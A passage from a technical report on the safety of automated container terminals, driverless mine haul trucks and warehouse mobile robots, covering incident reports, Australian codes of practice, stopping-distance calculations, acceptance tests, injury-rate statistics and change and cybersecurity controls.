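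Arguments for automating ports often start from history. In the Port Technology article *Automation and Safety in Container Terminals*, Sisson reports that dockworkers on the US West Coast suffered three to four injuries per full-time worker per year before 1960. By the late 1970s, after containers had replaced the handling of loose cargo, the rate was about 15 per 100 workers, or about 95% lower. Sisson then explores whether more automation could bring further benefits. The precedent is encouraging because containers, like automation, took people away from the load. But the fall in injuries came from replacing manual handling with manned machines, so it can't be used to predict the effect of removing the drivers. Estimates of injuries avoided at different degrees of automation are projections, and they need checking against accidents at terminals that have automated.

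GAO looked for data on the effects of port automation and found none, and the literature since 2018 was too thin for broad conclusions, so it relied on interviews with 34 organisations, 25 of them ports or terminal operators. One operator had recorded two or three injuries a month, and none in the months since it adopted automated gantry cranes. At an average of 2.5 injuries a month, three months without an injury would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so something had probably changed. The cranes could be the reason, but a new system may also handle less cargo at first or have fewer people working near it.

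Automation can reduce a terminal's injury count simply by reducing its staff. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* estimates that automation removes 50 to 60% of the labour needed per quay crane. If 100 workers have ten injuries a year and automation leaves 45 workers with the same individual risk, injuries fall to between four and five. The operator can truthfully report that injuries have more than halved, although each remaining worker is no safer than before. If the remaining jobs are the riskier ones, such as lashing, the injury rate per worker could rise.

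The safety evidence against automation is no stronger than the evidence for it. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) calls the safety evidence "not conclusive" and presents Auckland as a warning. It says that the port introduced automation in 2016 and set unrealistic productivity goals when the system disappointed, and that three stevedores died in the first four years. Auckland abandoned the project in 2022. But according to Daily Cargo News, the worker who died there in August 2020 was crushed by a container, reportedly during lashing on board a ship. Pressure to work faster could still have been a cause, but this death isn't evidence that driverless vehicles are dangerous. The UCLA Labor Center also relays an account of a battery fault that set fire to an AGV at Long Beach. An interviewee thought routine human oversight would probably have prevented the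 fire.

### Unions and operators

Operators argue that fewer people near heavy machines means fewer accidents. APM Terminals gives this reason for "separating 'man from machine'" at Maasvlakte II. Hutchison Ports can't rely on full separation, so it cites its sensors, speed limits and training instead. GAO interviewed 34 organisations, and some of them (between 12 and 22, by its definition) said that automation can improve safety.

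The unions' main objection is the loss of jobs, but they have also raised safety. At Felixstowe, Unite told the employer about "a number of safety concerns". In September 2025 the union said that the employer had responded, that talks were continuing, and that it would monitor the situation very carefully (Truck and Driver, *Port of Felixstowe doubles down on autonomous trucks*, 2025). Unite didn't list the concerns publicly, so outsiders can't judge them or the employer's response.

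On the US West Coast, the dockworkers' contract prohibits employers from automating the fitting and removal of twistlocks. This protects jobs but keeps people working close to the quay cranes. Laem Chabang's protected twistlock station is a possible compromise, because it moves the workers out of danger without replacing them. The UCLA Labor Center recommends that workers help to assess automated terminals and that ports share more operating data. For safety, the most useful data would be injuries per million containers and per million hours worked, reported separately for lashers, technicians and lorry drivers.

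## Driverless vehicles in mines

A surface mine has mixed traffic, as the port of Felixstowe does, but a haul truck can weigh nearly four times as much as a fully loaded port vehicle. Mines with driverless trucks usually compromise between segregation and shared space. They designate an autonomous operating zone and close it to the public and to vehicles without special equipment. Manned vehicles with that equipment work inside the zone while the driverless trucks keep running.

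At Roy Hill in Western Australia, 78 trucks converted to driverless operation have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 driverless vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China (Nordqvist, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*, 2026).

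Stopping the whole fleet for every entry would waste too much working time, as it would on Amazon's fenced floors. Graders and water carts have to maintain the roads all day, and excavators usually still have operators. No manufacturer had automated loading when *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* appeared in Australia's Mining Monthly, so the trucks kept returning to a machine with a person in it.

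### Who may enter the zone

The mining company Fortescue told Australia's Mining Monthly that it allows only specially fitted vehicles into its autonomous zones, and that only trained people may drive them there. A delivery lorry without the equipment needs an escort. If the control system tracks only the escort vehicle, the lorry has to stay close behind it.

A zone boundary may run for many kilometres and move as digging advances, so a continuous fence is rarely practical. The code *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), issued by the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, prefers hard barriers, such as windrows (long banks of earth), to cones or bollards for closing off roads and restricted areas. A windrow can stop a driver who has taken a wrong turn, even when the radio network is down. But the mine has to move the windrow whenever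 it moves the boundary on the digital map.

Special equipment in vehicles does not protect people on foot. The NSW Resources Regulator also wants mines to consider pedestrians who are there without permission, and people on structures such as a conveyor above a stockpile. Only the truck's own sensors, or a rule that the truck must stop first, can protect them.

### Reserved roads and tracked vehicles

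The details vary between suppliers, but a typical system protects the manned vehicles in the zone in four ways:

1. The control system assigns each driverless truck a path and reserves the next stretch of road for it, so that no other driverless truck can use that stretch.
2. Manned vehicles transmit their positions. The system projects a "safety bubble" around each one, and driverless trucks have to stay out of it.
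3. A screen in the manned vehicle displays the paths of nearby trucks.
4. Sensors on the truck look for obstacles that the control system doesn't know about.

The system can keep a driverless truck off a reserved stretch of road, but it can only show a human driver that the stretch is reserved. The NSW Resources Regulator uses "proximity detection" for systems that only warn and "collision avoidance" for those that act automatically. By these definitions, Rio Tinto's system provides both, since the company told Australia's Mining Monthly that the system alerts the people in an approaching passenger vehicle and stops the truck.

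Tracking can also fail more safely than the simple wearable tags described earlier. In one Western Australian incident, driverless trucks stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communications. The system had a record of those vehicles, so it could detect the lost signals and stop the trucks. It can't do this for a vehicle that was never registered, so the entry controls still matter.

### Underground loaders stop at a barrier

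Underground mines can use a stricter design. A driverless loader, known in Australia as a "bogger", collects broken rock in a tunnel and carries it to a tipping point. The tunnel walls enclose its route, so the mine only has to put barriers across the few openings. If a person or vehicle crosses a barrier, the loader stops. It should stay stopped until somebody has checked that the enclosed section is empty and reset the barrier. While the loader runs, the section closely resembles a confined zone as ISO 3691-4 defines it.

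The barrier must be far enough away that the loader can stop before it reaches anyone who crosses the barrier. A loader travelling at 20 km/h needs about 13 m and nearly four seconds to stop, assuming a response time of 1 s and braking at 2 m/s². A person walking towards it covers 6 m in that time, so the barrier must be at least 19 m from the nearest point the loader can reach. If a vehicle could drive through the barrier at 20 km/h, the distance rises to 34 m. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety lists remote-control barriers among the features that tunnel designers should leave room for.

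In an underground mine, one crossing usually interrupts a single loader or a small group. A surface mine has no tunnel walls, and its trucks share the same few main roads, so stopping machines for each crossing would interrupt far more work.

### An intersection that existed only in software

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision in an open pit. A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive a loop so it could line up under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted the intersection on the ground.

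A manned water cart was approaching the driverless truck from the opposite direction. The cart's driver didn't know that their paths would cross, and tried to get out of the way after realising they would. The vehicles collided, causing minor injuries to the driver and significant damage to the truck. The truck had detected the cart in its path, but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time.

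WorkSafe WA doesn't give the truck's response time or braking rate. With an assumed response of 1 s and braking at 2 m/s², the stopping formula used earlier for warehouse trucks gives 11 m before the brakes act and 31 m of braking, or 42 m in all. The result depends heavily on the road:

| Conditions at 40 km/h | Stopping distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 s response, 2 m/s², level road | 42 m |
| 1 s response, 4.6 m/s², level road | 25 m |
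| 2 s response, 4.6 m/s², level road | 36 m |
| 1 s response, 2 m/s² on the level, but going down a 1-in-10 slope | 72 m |
| 1 s response, 1 m/s², slippery level road | 73 m |

The deceleration of 4.6 m/s² corresponds to the friction factor of 0.47 that the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety suggests for a good, dry road when a mine has no measurements of its own. A loaded truck's brakes may produce less deceleration than the road surface allows, so a mine should test its own trucks.

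The water cart was also moving, so if both vehicles were travelling at 40 km/h and braked as in the table's first row, they needed a combined 84 m to stop. At 20 km/h the truck alone would have needed 13 m instead of 42 m, so a lower speed limit before turns across oncoming traffic would have helped considerably.

The cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. At 40 km/h, a driver who checks such a screen every ten seconds travels 111 m between glances, more than the 84 m the two vehicles needed. The driver also has to watch the road and, in a water cart, control the spray.

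A sign at the intersection would have warned the driver even if they hadn't looked at the screen. Mines shouldn't release a new intersection in the control system until someone confirms the signs are up. Signs may be impractical for a loop that will exist for only an hour, in which case the control room can hold the driverless truck until manned vehicles have passed.

### Trucks that moved when the reason for stopping disappeared

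The near miss with two trucks, mentioned in the section on ports, began when a communications trailer failed. The trucks stopped, and staff assumed they had lost their connection and couldn't resume driverless operation. Two operators went out to recover them by hand.

WorkSafe Western Australia later determined that both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communications, and the safety bubble around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving. The trucks were in "exception" mode rather than suspended, so they were not safe to approach.

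Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the silent vehicles in the control system. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble vanished. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The system initially responded safely, but danger arose when people removed a safety control without knowing what it was preventing. WorkSafe Western Australia also found that the operators hadn't looked at the trucks' mode lights, that the trucks didn't detect a person about to board, and that earlier communications problems may have made people less alert to the hazard.

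A horn is a weak last defence. For trucks with drivers, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends sounding two beeps and waiting five seconds before driving forward. A person can walk 8 m in that time, roughly the width of a large haul truck, but somebody halfway up the boarding ladder may be unable to get clear.

At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a driverless truck reversed into a manned excavator after a communications outage, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. During the outage, the excavator's operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back. The truck, already in position for loading, began to reverse and hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom out of the way. The collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder but injured nobody.

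Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the incident involved no equipment defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called it a failure in safety systems. Both can be right, because the truck could have worked as designed and still been allowed to reverse while somebody was on the ground. As with the forklift at the bottling plant, the cause of the stop had cleared but the person was still in danger.

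Drivers can make a similar mistake. In February 2025, a driven haul truck reversed into a 49-tonne excavator in New South Wales, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with an excavator* (2025). The truck driver thought he had reached the excavator operator by radio, but he was talking to someone else from the contractor. A truck, with or without a driver, should reverse towards an excavator only after the excavator's operator has confirmed that it may.

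The two communications failures suggest this recovery procedure:

1. The control room finds out why each truck has stopped, rather than assuming that they all stopped for the same reason.
2. It suspends any truck that people will approach, so that a change elsewhere in the system can't release it.
3. The recovery crew checks the truck's mode lights from a safe distance, and stays away if they don't confirm the suspension.
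4. One person boards and takes manual control before anyone else comes close.
5. Nobody deactivates a silent vehicle until the crew has found it and accounted for the people around it.
6. When communications return, trucks near manned machines wait until each operator confirms being back in the cab.

The last step takes a few minutes after each outage. The third step depends on people's discipline, so the mine should also reduce the number of recoveries. If two outages a week each strand five trucks, crews approach 520 trucks a year. If they forget to check the lights once in 100 approaches, they walk up to a truck without knowing its mode about five times a year. A second communications path would avoid many of those trips.

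### Collisions between driverless trucks

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine backed into a parked one. No people or manned vehicles were involved, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek*. The Mining.com article *Not so autonomous* attributed the crash to a Wi-Fi outage. Fortescue's chief executive said the crash was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", CIO Australia reported.

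If the Wi-Fi did fail, the disagreement is partly about whether the network is part of the "autonomous system", which for safety purposes it is. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, says that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when it loses communications. In a conventional operation, a driver whose radio had failed would still have to avoid backing into a parked truck.

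Five weeks later, on 16 March, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine. The road was slick after heavy rain, and one truck slid into the other. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h, according to Mining Technology. An official from the state's mines department said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed to account for the unexpected rain, and the department issued an improvement notice.

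A driver who feels the wheels slip will usually slow down for the next bend, but a driverless truck needs a sensor, a rule or a control room operator to make it do so. At 27 km/h, a truck that takes 1 s to respond and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 22 m. If rain halves the braking rate, the truck needs 36 m, and would have to slow to about 20 km/h to stop within 22 m. The mine can set that limit in advance and apply it to the whole fleet as soon as rain starts, which is faster than calling each driver by radio.

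Removing drivers clearly helps when an incident damages the truck. In January 2018 lightning struck an unloaded driverless truck on a ramp, and a front tyre exploded. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260* describes extensive damage to the upper structure, including the cab, where a driver would have been sitting. The mine operator kept people away until it had established that the area was safe to inspect.

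### The dispute at Escondida

At Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, BHP and a workers' union disagree about how far automation has taken people out of danger. The dispute began less than a month after BHP announced that it had fully automated 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. The union said that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before, but it reported no injuries (Cambero, Siniawski et al., *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*).

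BHP said that one of the accidents had happened in March. It said the collision with the shovel had put nobody at risk and was still under investigation. The company also said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material is moved in the open pit. The head of the union, Patricio Tapia, pointed out that workers still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining roads.

BHP's and Tapia's statements don't necessarily conflict, because BHP was talking about moving material and Tapia was talking about the work around it. But if the shovel had an operator in its cab, BHP must have counted a person inside a large machine as not exposed. That may be reasonable for a low-speed bump, but the operator can also be on the ground, as at Goonyella. BHP could settle much of the argument by publishing how many hours people spend in the zone while trucks are running, listed by task and by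 whether they are on foot or in a vehicle.

### What manned trucks do

Mines with human-driven trucks have the same conflict between heavy and light vehicles. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who drove a light vehicle into a controlled area at night without calling the person in charge. They had watched an empty haul truck leave and assumed it was safe to enter. A loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h hit them as they were leaving.

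The light vehicle caught on the truck's emergency ladder, and the truck pushed it backwards for about 40 m down a recently watered ramp. The truck stopped only when the people in the light vehicle reached its driver by radio. Under the assumptions used for report 226, a truck at that speed could stop in about 13 m on level ground, or 21 m down a 1-in-10 slope. Even allowing for the wet surface, the main problem was that the driver didn't know there was a reason to stop.

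A driverless truck would probably have stopped earlier if its control system had been tracking the light vehicle. If the vehicle was untracked, the truck might still have hit it, depending on its sensors. Entering a mine without permission is therefore dangerous whether or not the trucks have drivers, since a driver may also fail to notice a small vehicle.

Early on 24 July 2026, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided on a haul road at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing the light vehicle's passenger and injuring its driver. Resources Safety and Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) confirms that the truck had a driver, who was unhurt, so it was not driverless. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) cited early reports that the truck had reversed over the vehicle, but the regulator's alert, issued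 the same day, did not confirm how the collision happened.

Another worker had died at Queensland's Byerwen coal mine in August 2024, also after an interaction between a light vehicle and a haul truck, according to Resources Safety and Health Queensland's *Update to Byerwen coal mine directive* (2024). None of the driverless collisions described here killed anyone, but that doesn't show that driverless trucks are safer, because driven trucks may have run for many more hours near light vehicles.

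Mines can also give trucks with drivers some of the protection that driverless fleets have. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety now requires mine operators to consider collision avoidance and proximity detection, or explain why they didn't. These systems can share vehicle positions by radio and warn drivers, and some can stop the truck. A mine deciding whether to automate should therefore compare driverless trucks with driven trucks that have this equipment, so that it doesn't attribute a benefit of tracking to removing the driver.

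Accident reports also need to record whether the truck was in autonomous or manual mode. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, a haul truck crushed the light vehicle of a worker who was doing maintenance on it. The truck could run without a driver but was in manual mode at the time, according to OHS Career's *Truck crush triggers probe*. It would therefore be wrong to count this as a driverless accident.

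### What the mining codes require

The NSW Resources Regulator quotes the definition of autonomous mode in ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining machines. In this mode, the machine performs all safety-critical functions, though an operator may still provide a destination or navigation input. The truck in report 226 could therefore count as autonomous even though a person in the control room had told it to turn right. That person chose the route without having to watch for the water cart, so the control system had to check that the route was safe.

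Three Australian documents turn these ideas into site practice:

| | Western Australia's autonomous mining code, 2015 | Western Australia's road and traffic code, August 2026 | New South Wales guideline, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | Separate driverless and manned fleets where possible; consider separate roads for light vehicles | Separate roads for heavy and lighter vehicles where practicable | Assess access to the zone and egress from it |
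| Failures and recovery | Systems shut down to a safe condition; procedures for recovering trucks | Consider how people reach and recover driverless vehicles | Assess communications, mode selection, isolation and how people approach a machine |
| Weather and roads | Stopping work in adverse weather, as an example | Procedures for rain, lightning and fog; consider overwatered roads | Assess changes in the weather |
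| Incidents to report | Movement without a command, failure to stop, leaving the designated area through a malfunction | The state's general rules on notifiable incidents | Loss of control, unintended movement, failure to stop, collisions |

The 2015 code came from a working group of mine operators, manufacturers and the regulator, which also held a workshop with the ISO committee drafting ISO 17757. One risk the code lists is failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one, which is what went wrong in report 226. But Mining Technology pointed out after the Jimblebar collision that the code gave no specific guidance on heavy rain.

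The 2026 code covers all mine traffic and has only a short section on autonomous machines, which refers readers to the 2015 code for details. Its general rules are stricter on stopping distances, requiring the distance between vehicles to exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst-braking vehicle in the worst conditions, including a wet downhill road, a full load and bald tyres. In a worked example, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety warns that a 50 m gap may be too short at 40 km/h, because a vehicle with a combined delay of 2 s has only 27.8 m left for braking and would need 31 m if it decelerated at 2 m/s².

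The 2026 code also says that where a mine can't separate vehicles by size, it should set up restricted working areas, in which all mobile machinery must stop before pedestrians or ancillary vehicles enter. This rule would be hard to apply to a whole autonomous zone, because one surveyor entering it could halt the fleet. A mine can keep such areas small, for instance around a single excavator, and rely on tracking and reserved roads elsewhere.

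The New South Wales regulator doesn't accept automation that increases the risk to workers, whatever the reason for introducing it. Mines should identify their critical controls, which are those whose failure would significantly raise the risk, and check them routinely. By that test, the safety bubble in report 286 was a critical control, and staff shouldn't have been able to remove it without a check on who was near the trucks.

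Regulators and unions disagree about how specific such rules should be. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, told a conference that a risk-based approach lets the technology keep developing, while Hill wants Queensland's law updated and clear guidelines on restarting machinery. Road layouts and sensors differ too much between mines for one detailed rulebook. But restarting after a communications failure is similar enough everywhere to justify a firm rule that no truck may move near a manned machine until that machine's operator confirms that everyone is clear.

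Under the 2015 code, a truck that fails to start on command is not a reportable incident. A stationary truck rarely hurts anyone, but each unexplained stop may send a person out to it, and the earlier communications problems described in report 286 may have made the crew less careful. Mines should therefore keep their own count of these stops and of how often people walk up to a truck because of them.

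## Testing a site and keeping it safe as it changes

A truck with a working scanner and good brakes can still be dangerous at a particular site if an aisle is narrower than on the drawing or the dock gets wet when it rains. Somebody therefore has to test the site as well as the truck, and test again when either changes.

### Who has to show what

R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, has a separate part for each of three parties, and each part refers to a different environment:

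| Who | What they have to show | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer (Part 1) | The robot is safe within stated limits | Specified: any site that meets those limits |
| Integrator (Part 2) | The robots, loads and stations work together safely on this floor | Deployed: the site as installed |
| Site operator (Part 3) | The application stays safe in daily use | Current: the site as it is today |

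The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 assumes a temperature of at least 5 °C for normal indoor use, according to TÜV Rheinland. If an unheated loading dock falls to −5 °C in January, the integrator has to assess the truck for the cold, choose another truck or keep the truck off the dock. But if the dock was heated when the trucks arrived and the site later turns off the heating, the site operator has to notice that the dock may now get colder than 5 °C.

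Franklin warns in *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards* that an existing building may not match the environment the manufacturer specified, and that the integrator then needs a plan for the resulting hazards. A site that installs three robots by itself is its own integrator. SICK's *Coffee & Compliance*, a talk by the chair of the R15.08 subcommittee, covers cases where a user later has to become the integrator to add protective measures.

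ISO 3691-4 is less clear about who does the work. Its clause on commissioning comes under "information for use", which the manufacturer writes, but somebody has to carry out the tests on site. Franklin explains that ISO standards are not allowed to set requirements for users, whereas Pilz reads ISO 3691-4 as including some. A purchase contract can settle the matter by naming who prepares the floor, who runs each test and who signs the result.

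The contract should also cover equipment that the site provides. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in its code for mines that use driverless machines, expects the supplier to pass on information about the remaining risks and the mine operator to audit its own radios, servers and Wi-Fi against the supplier's requirements.

### An acceptance procedure

The order of these tests matters because a truck's speed and scanner fields often depend on the map. If the map is wrong, the later tests may check the wrong settings.

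| Test | The site fails if |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Compare the zone map with the floor | A difference would change a zone's class or speed limit |
| 2. Test detection | A rigid part of the truck or load touches a test piece, even once |
| 3. Measure stopping distance on the worst surface | The longest stop exceeds what the protective field allows |
| 4. Open every gate | A person could reach a moving truck, or closing the gate restarts one |
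| 5. Cut communications | A truck travels further than planned, or restarts near people when the link returns |
| 6. Rehearse a recovery | Someone approaches before confirming that the truck can't move |

After a failed test, the site should find the cause and repeat every test that the repair could affect. Rerunning the test without fixing the cause is misleading, because a truck that fails one run in four has a 75% chance of passing the next.

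Two people check the zone map by walking every route with a tape measure and the dimensions of the widest load. They measure at the narrowest points, such as pillars, door frames and fire extinguishers, and confirm that the positions of the signs, gates and muting points match the map.

Clause 5.2 of ISO 3691-4 sets out the tests for detecting people. A 2022 draft of R15.08's second part, quoted by Pratt, required test pieces instead of human volunteers, positioned to represent people standing, sitting, kneeling and lying prone. According to ASTM, the 2012 edition of B56.5 discusses tests at 50% and 100% of rated speed. The slower test is useful because the truck may use a different scanner field at that speed, and a full-speed test wouldn't reveal a mistake in that field.

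Testing at two speeds, with an empty and a full truck, and with four postures gives 16 combinations. Running each combination three times makes 48 runs, which take four hours at five minutes each.

**Stopping distance.** The truck in the earlier example had a 1.8 m protective field at 1.5 m/s, including about 0.2 m for brake wear and the general supplement, so with new brakes it has to stop within about 1.6 m. If ten stops with the heaviest load average 1.5 m but one takes 1.7 m, the truck fails, because a person may be in front of it during that stop. The same measurement later shows when the brakes need replacing. Once the truck needs 1.7 m to stop, it has used up the allowance for wear.

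Testers open each gate while trucks are running, first from outside and then from inside, and record which trucks stop and how long they take. A switch wired to the wrong section may promptly stop trucks elsewhere while those near the gate keep moving. If a gate is meant to stay locked until the trucks have stopped, testers also try to open it before then.

Testers check the response to lost communications by disconnecting one truck, then a radio access point, then the fleet server. A truck moving at 1.5 m/s that tolerates two seconds without a signal travels 3 m before it begins to respond, and about 4.6 m in total before it stops. In a confined zone without active personnel detection, the truck could kill a technician within that distance. Slow or intermittent links are also worth testing, and NIST lists a proposed standard practice for impairing communications in tests of these vehicles.

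The site has to decide beforehand what each truck should do when it loses its signal. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) calls for approved exit states, which are conditions a robot should enter when the system withdraws its authorization. Stopping at once is usually right, but a truck in a fire doorway might first have to clear it at crawling speed, with its own detection still active.

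To test recovery, the supervisor stops a loaded truck somewhere awkward, preferably on the night shift, and the crew recovers it using the written procedure. If they have to phone the supplier's engineer, the procedure isn't ready. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends desktop exercises and drills involving everyone on site. It also says emergency teams should know which controls they need before entering an autonomous area, since an ambulance crew may arrive while trucks are still running.

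The department's code also recommends that testers be able to trace each result to the system version they tested, and that there be a formal process for unresolved defects. A supplier's promise to fix a muting fault in the next update shouldn't count as a pass. The site could open without the affected station, or keep a person there until the update passes its own test.

### Why a clean record proves little at first

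Even 48 successful detection runs show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. On a floor with 720,000 encounters a year, a 6% failure rate would mean more than 40,000 failures a year. Acceptance tests are good at finding wrong settings and bad wiring, but evidence about rare failures must come from the performance-level calculations and, eventually, from operation.

Operating experience accumulates slowly. If injuries happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of having none in N hours is e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

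e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

A fleet of 50 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 300,000 robot-hours annually. With no injuries at all, the bound falls like this:

| Time without an injury | Robot-hours | Upper bound per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 25,000 | 120 |
| 1 year | 300,000 | 10 |
| 3 years | 900,000 | 3.3 |
| 10 years | 3,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that the rate is below one injury per million hours takes ten years without an injury. A single injury in that period raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 16 years.

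The bound is the highest injury rate that the record can't yet rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. A site with a true rate of one injury per million hours has a 74% chance of a first year without an injury, while a site three times as dangerous has a 41% chance. A manager therefore learns very little from an injury-free first year about which of the two sites this is.

Some hours also provide less evidence than others. If half the fleet's hours are at night in empty aisles, only 150,000 hours a year provide evidence about safety around people, and the bound after one year is 20 per million hours. A major software update has a similar effect, because the earlier hours were run on the old software.

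A supplier can collect hours faster. With 5,000 robots across its customers' sites, it would reach three million in about five weeks. But this evidence applies to a given site only if the robots elsewhere run the same software on similar floors and the customers report every injury. The gaps in the national records are a reason to ask how the supplier learns of injuries.

### Signs that a site is getting worse

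Injuries are too rare to guide a site in its first years, so it has to track events that happen every day, such as protective stops. If a fleet averages 400 stops a week, chance alone would usually move the count by no more than about 40, so a week with 500 stops needs an explanation. Stops often come in clusters, which widens the normal range, but a few months of data will show how wide it is. The site should count stops per operating hour, or every busy season will look like a decline in safety.

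| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protective stops rise | Dirty scanner, goods left in an aisle, a new walking route | Sort the stops by truck and by place |
| Protective stops suddenly fall | Someone shortened a field | Compare the settings with the approved ones and run a test piece |
| Muting lasts too long | A field stays muted after docking | Review every long muting period |
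| A gate stays open, or never opens in the log | Someone propped it or bypassed its switch | Inspect the gate and switch |
| Technicians clear more faults than the gate log explains | Unreported entries | Ask what makes the official entry slow |

If one truck accounts for most of the extra stops, its scanner probably needs cleaning or replacing. If every truck stops at the same place, the cause is more likely in the aisle.

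Throughput improves when protective stops become less frequent, so people can easily mistake the change for good news, even when it happened because a technician shortened a protective field to get rid of nuisance stops.

Muting only needs to last as long as the task that requires it. The truck in the earlier example docks in 10 s, so the control system could flag any muting longer than 15 s and stop the truck after 20 s. If the truck also needs muting while it transfers a load, these limits should include that time.

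A propped-open gate needs urgent attention because trucks should not be able to run while it is open. If they do, someone has defeated the interlock, and the section should stay shut down until a technician has repaired and tested the interlock. Managers should agree in advance what justifies stopping a section, because it is much harder to stop one without that agreement when lorries are waiting.

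Unreported entries need a different response, because punishing the first person who admits one will probably stop others from coming forward. As with other shortcuts, making official entry quicker is more likely to help.

### Controlling changes

The user part of R15.08 covers management of change for both the robots and their current environment, according to A3. Changes to the environment are easier to miss, because the people who move racks or hire staff may not think they are changing a robot system.

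| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New route | Clearances, blind corners, signs | Tests 1 to 3 on that route |
| Moved rack | Zone class and speed limit | Test 1, and test 2 if the fields change |
| New mirror, glass door or reflective strip | Scanner measurements | Test 2 nearby |
| Heavier or wider load | Braking, stability, clearances | Tests 1 to 3 |
| Software update | Fields, muting, restart, communications | Tests 2 to 5, as far as the update could affect them |
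| New shift or temporary staff | Entry and recovery | Training and test 6 |

Small changes to a layout can lower a truck's speed limit. In a 2.1 m aisle, a one-metre-wide truck in the centre has 550 mm on each side. If someone moves a rack 10 cm into the aisle, that side has only 450 mm, and under the 2020 figures it becomes an operating hazard zone with a limit of 1.2 m/s. Recentring the route leaves exactly 500 mm on each side, but full speed requires "more than 500 mm".

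New surfaces are easier to overlook than new racks. The R15.08 draft that Pratt quotes warned that mirrors, glass doors, very dark objects and retroreflectors could make safety sensors malfunction, and required the integrator to document limits on adding them. The facilities department should have a copy of those limits because it buys the doors.

Staffing changes can undermine the case for letting people and autonomous machines share a floor. If 100 temporary workers start on Monday without training, the shared aisles begin to resemble a public zone, which ISO 3691-4 excludes from its scope. The site could keep these workers out of shared aisles until they are trained.

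The Department of Mines and Petroleum calls for approval before anyone changes the design or configuration, a process that triggers testing afterwards, and a log of changes to the system and its operating practices. For a warehouse, one page per change may be enough, stating what will change, which tests it affects, who approved it and how to undo it. The person who wants the change should not be the one who approves it. The page should also record a check that the physical floor matches the new map, made before trucks use the map. That check would have caught the unmarked intersection in the Western Australian collision.

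Strict change control slows down work, and people may respond by making small changes without recording them. A site can reduce this temptation by approving some changes in advance. For example, a planner could reroute trucks between aisles that have already passed the tests, at speeds already tested, but would need approval for any new aisle, higher speed or changed field. Repeating the full acceptance tests once a year would catch minor changes that have added up.

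Repairs also count as changes. The draft that Pratt quotes didn't allow robot components back into service after maintenance until someone had validated that they worked safely. A replacement scanner mounted at a slight angle could pass its self-test and still monitor the wrong part of the floor, so the technician should run a test piece past it.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A modification is substantial, roughly, if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it requires new protective measures. A site that wants to raise its trucks' top speed should therefore ask the manufacturer first.

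### Changes made over the network

An attacker or a careless employee can change a safety setting remotely. If someone loads the scanner field meant for 0.3 m/s into a truck travelling at 1.5 m/s, the truck can hit a person before it begins to brake. A performance level doesn't cover this, because the scanner and brakes are working as configured.

The most important precaution is to keep the safety controller separate from the route planner. An attacker who controls only the planner can send trucks to the wrong aisle or stop the fleet, but the protective stop still works. The danger is greater where protection depends on the network, as with software blocks around technicians, remote resets and gates that unlock on a message from the fleet server. The site should list these functions and, where possible, move each one to a safety-rated system or back it up with a physical key.

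For the settings that remain, a site can take several inexpensive steps:

- Require someone to be at the truck, with a key or personal password, to change a scanner field.
- Compare each truck's safety settings with the approved file every day, and keep a truck out of service if they differ.
- Leave the supplier's remote access switched off except during an agreed visit.
- Try to change a safety setting from an office computer during the acceptance tests. If the change goes through, the site fails.

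Cutting off communications to contain an attack should stop the trucks safely, as test 5 will have confirmed. But an attacker who repeatedly stops the fleet also forces people to go out and recover it, so repeated unexplained stops need a security check as well as a visit from a technician.

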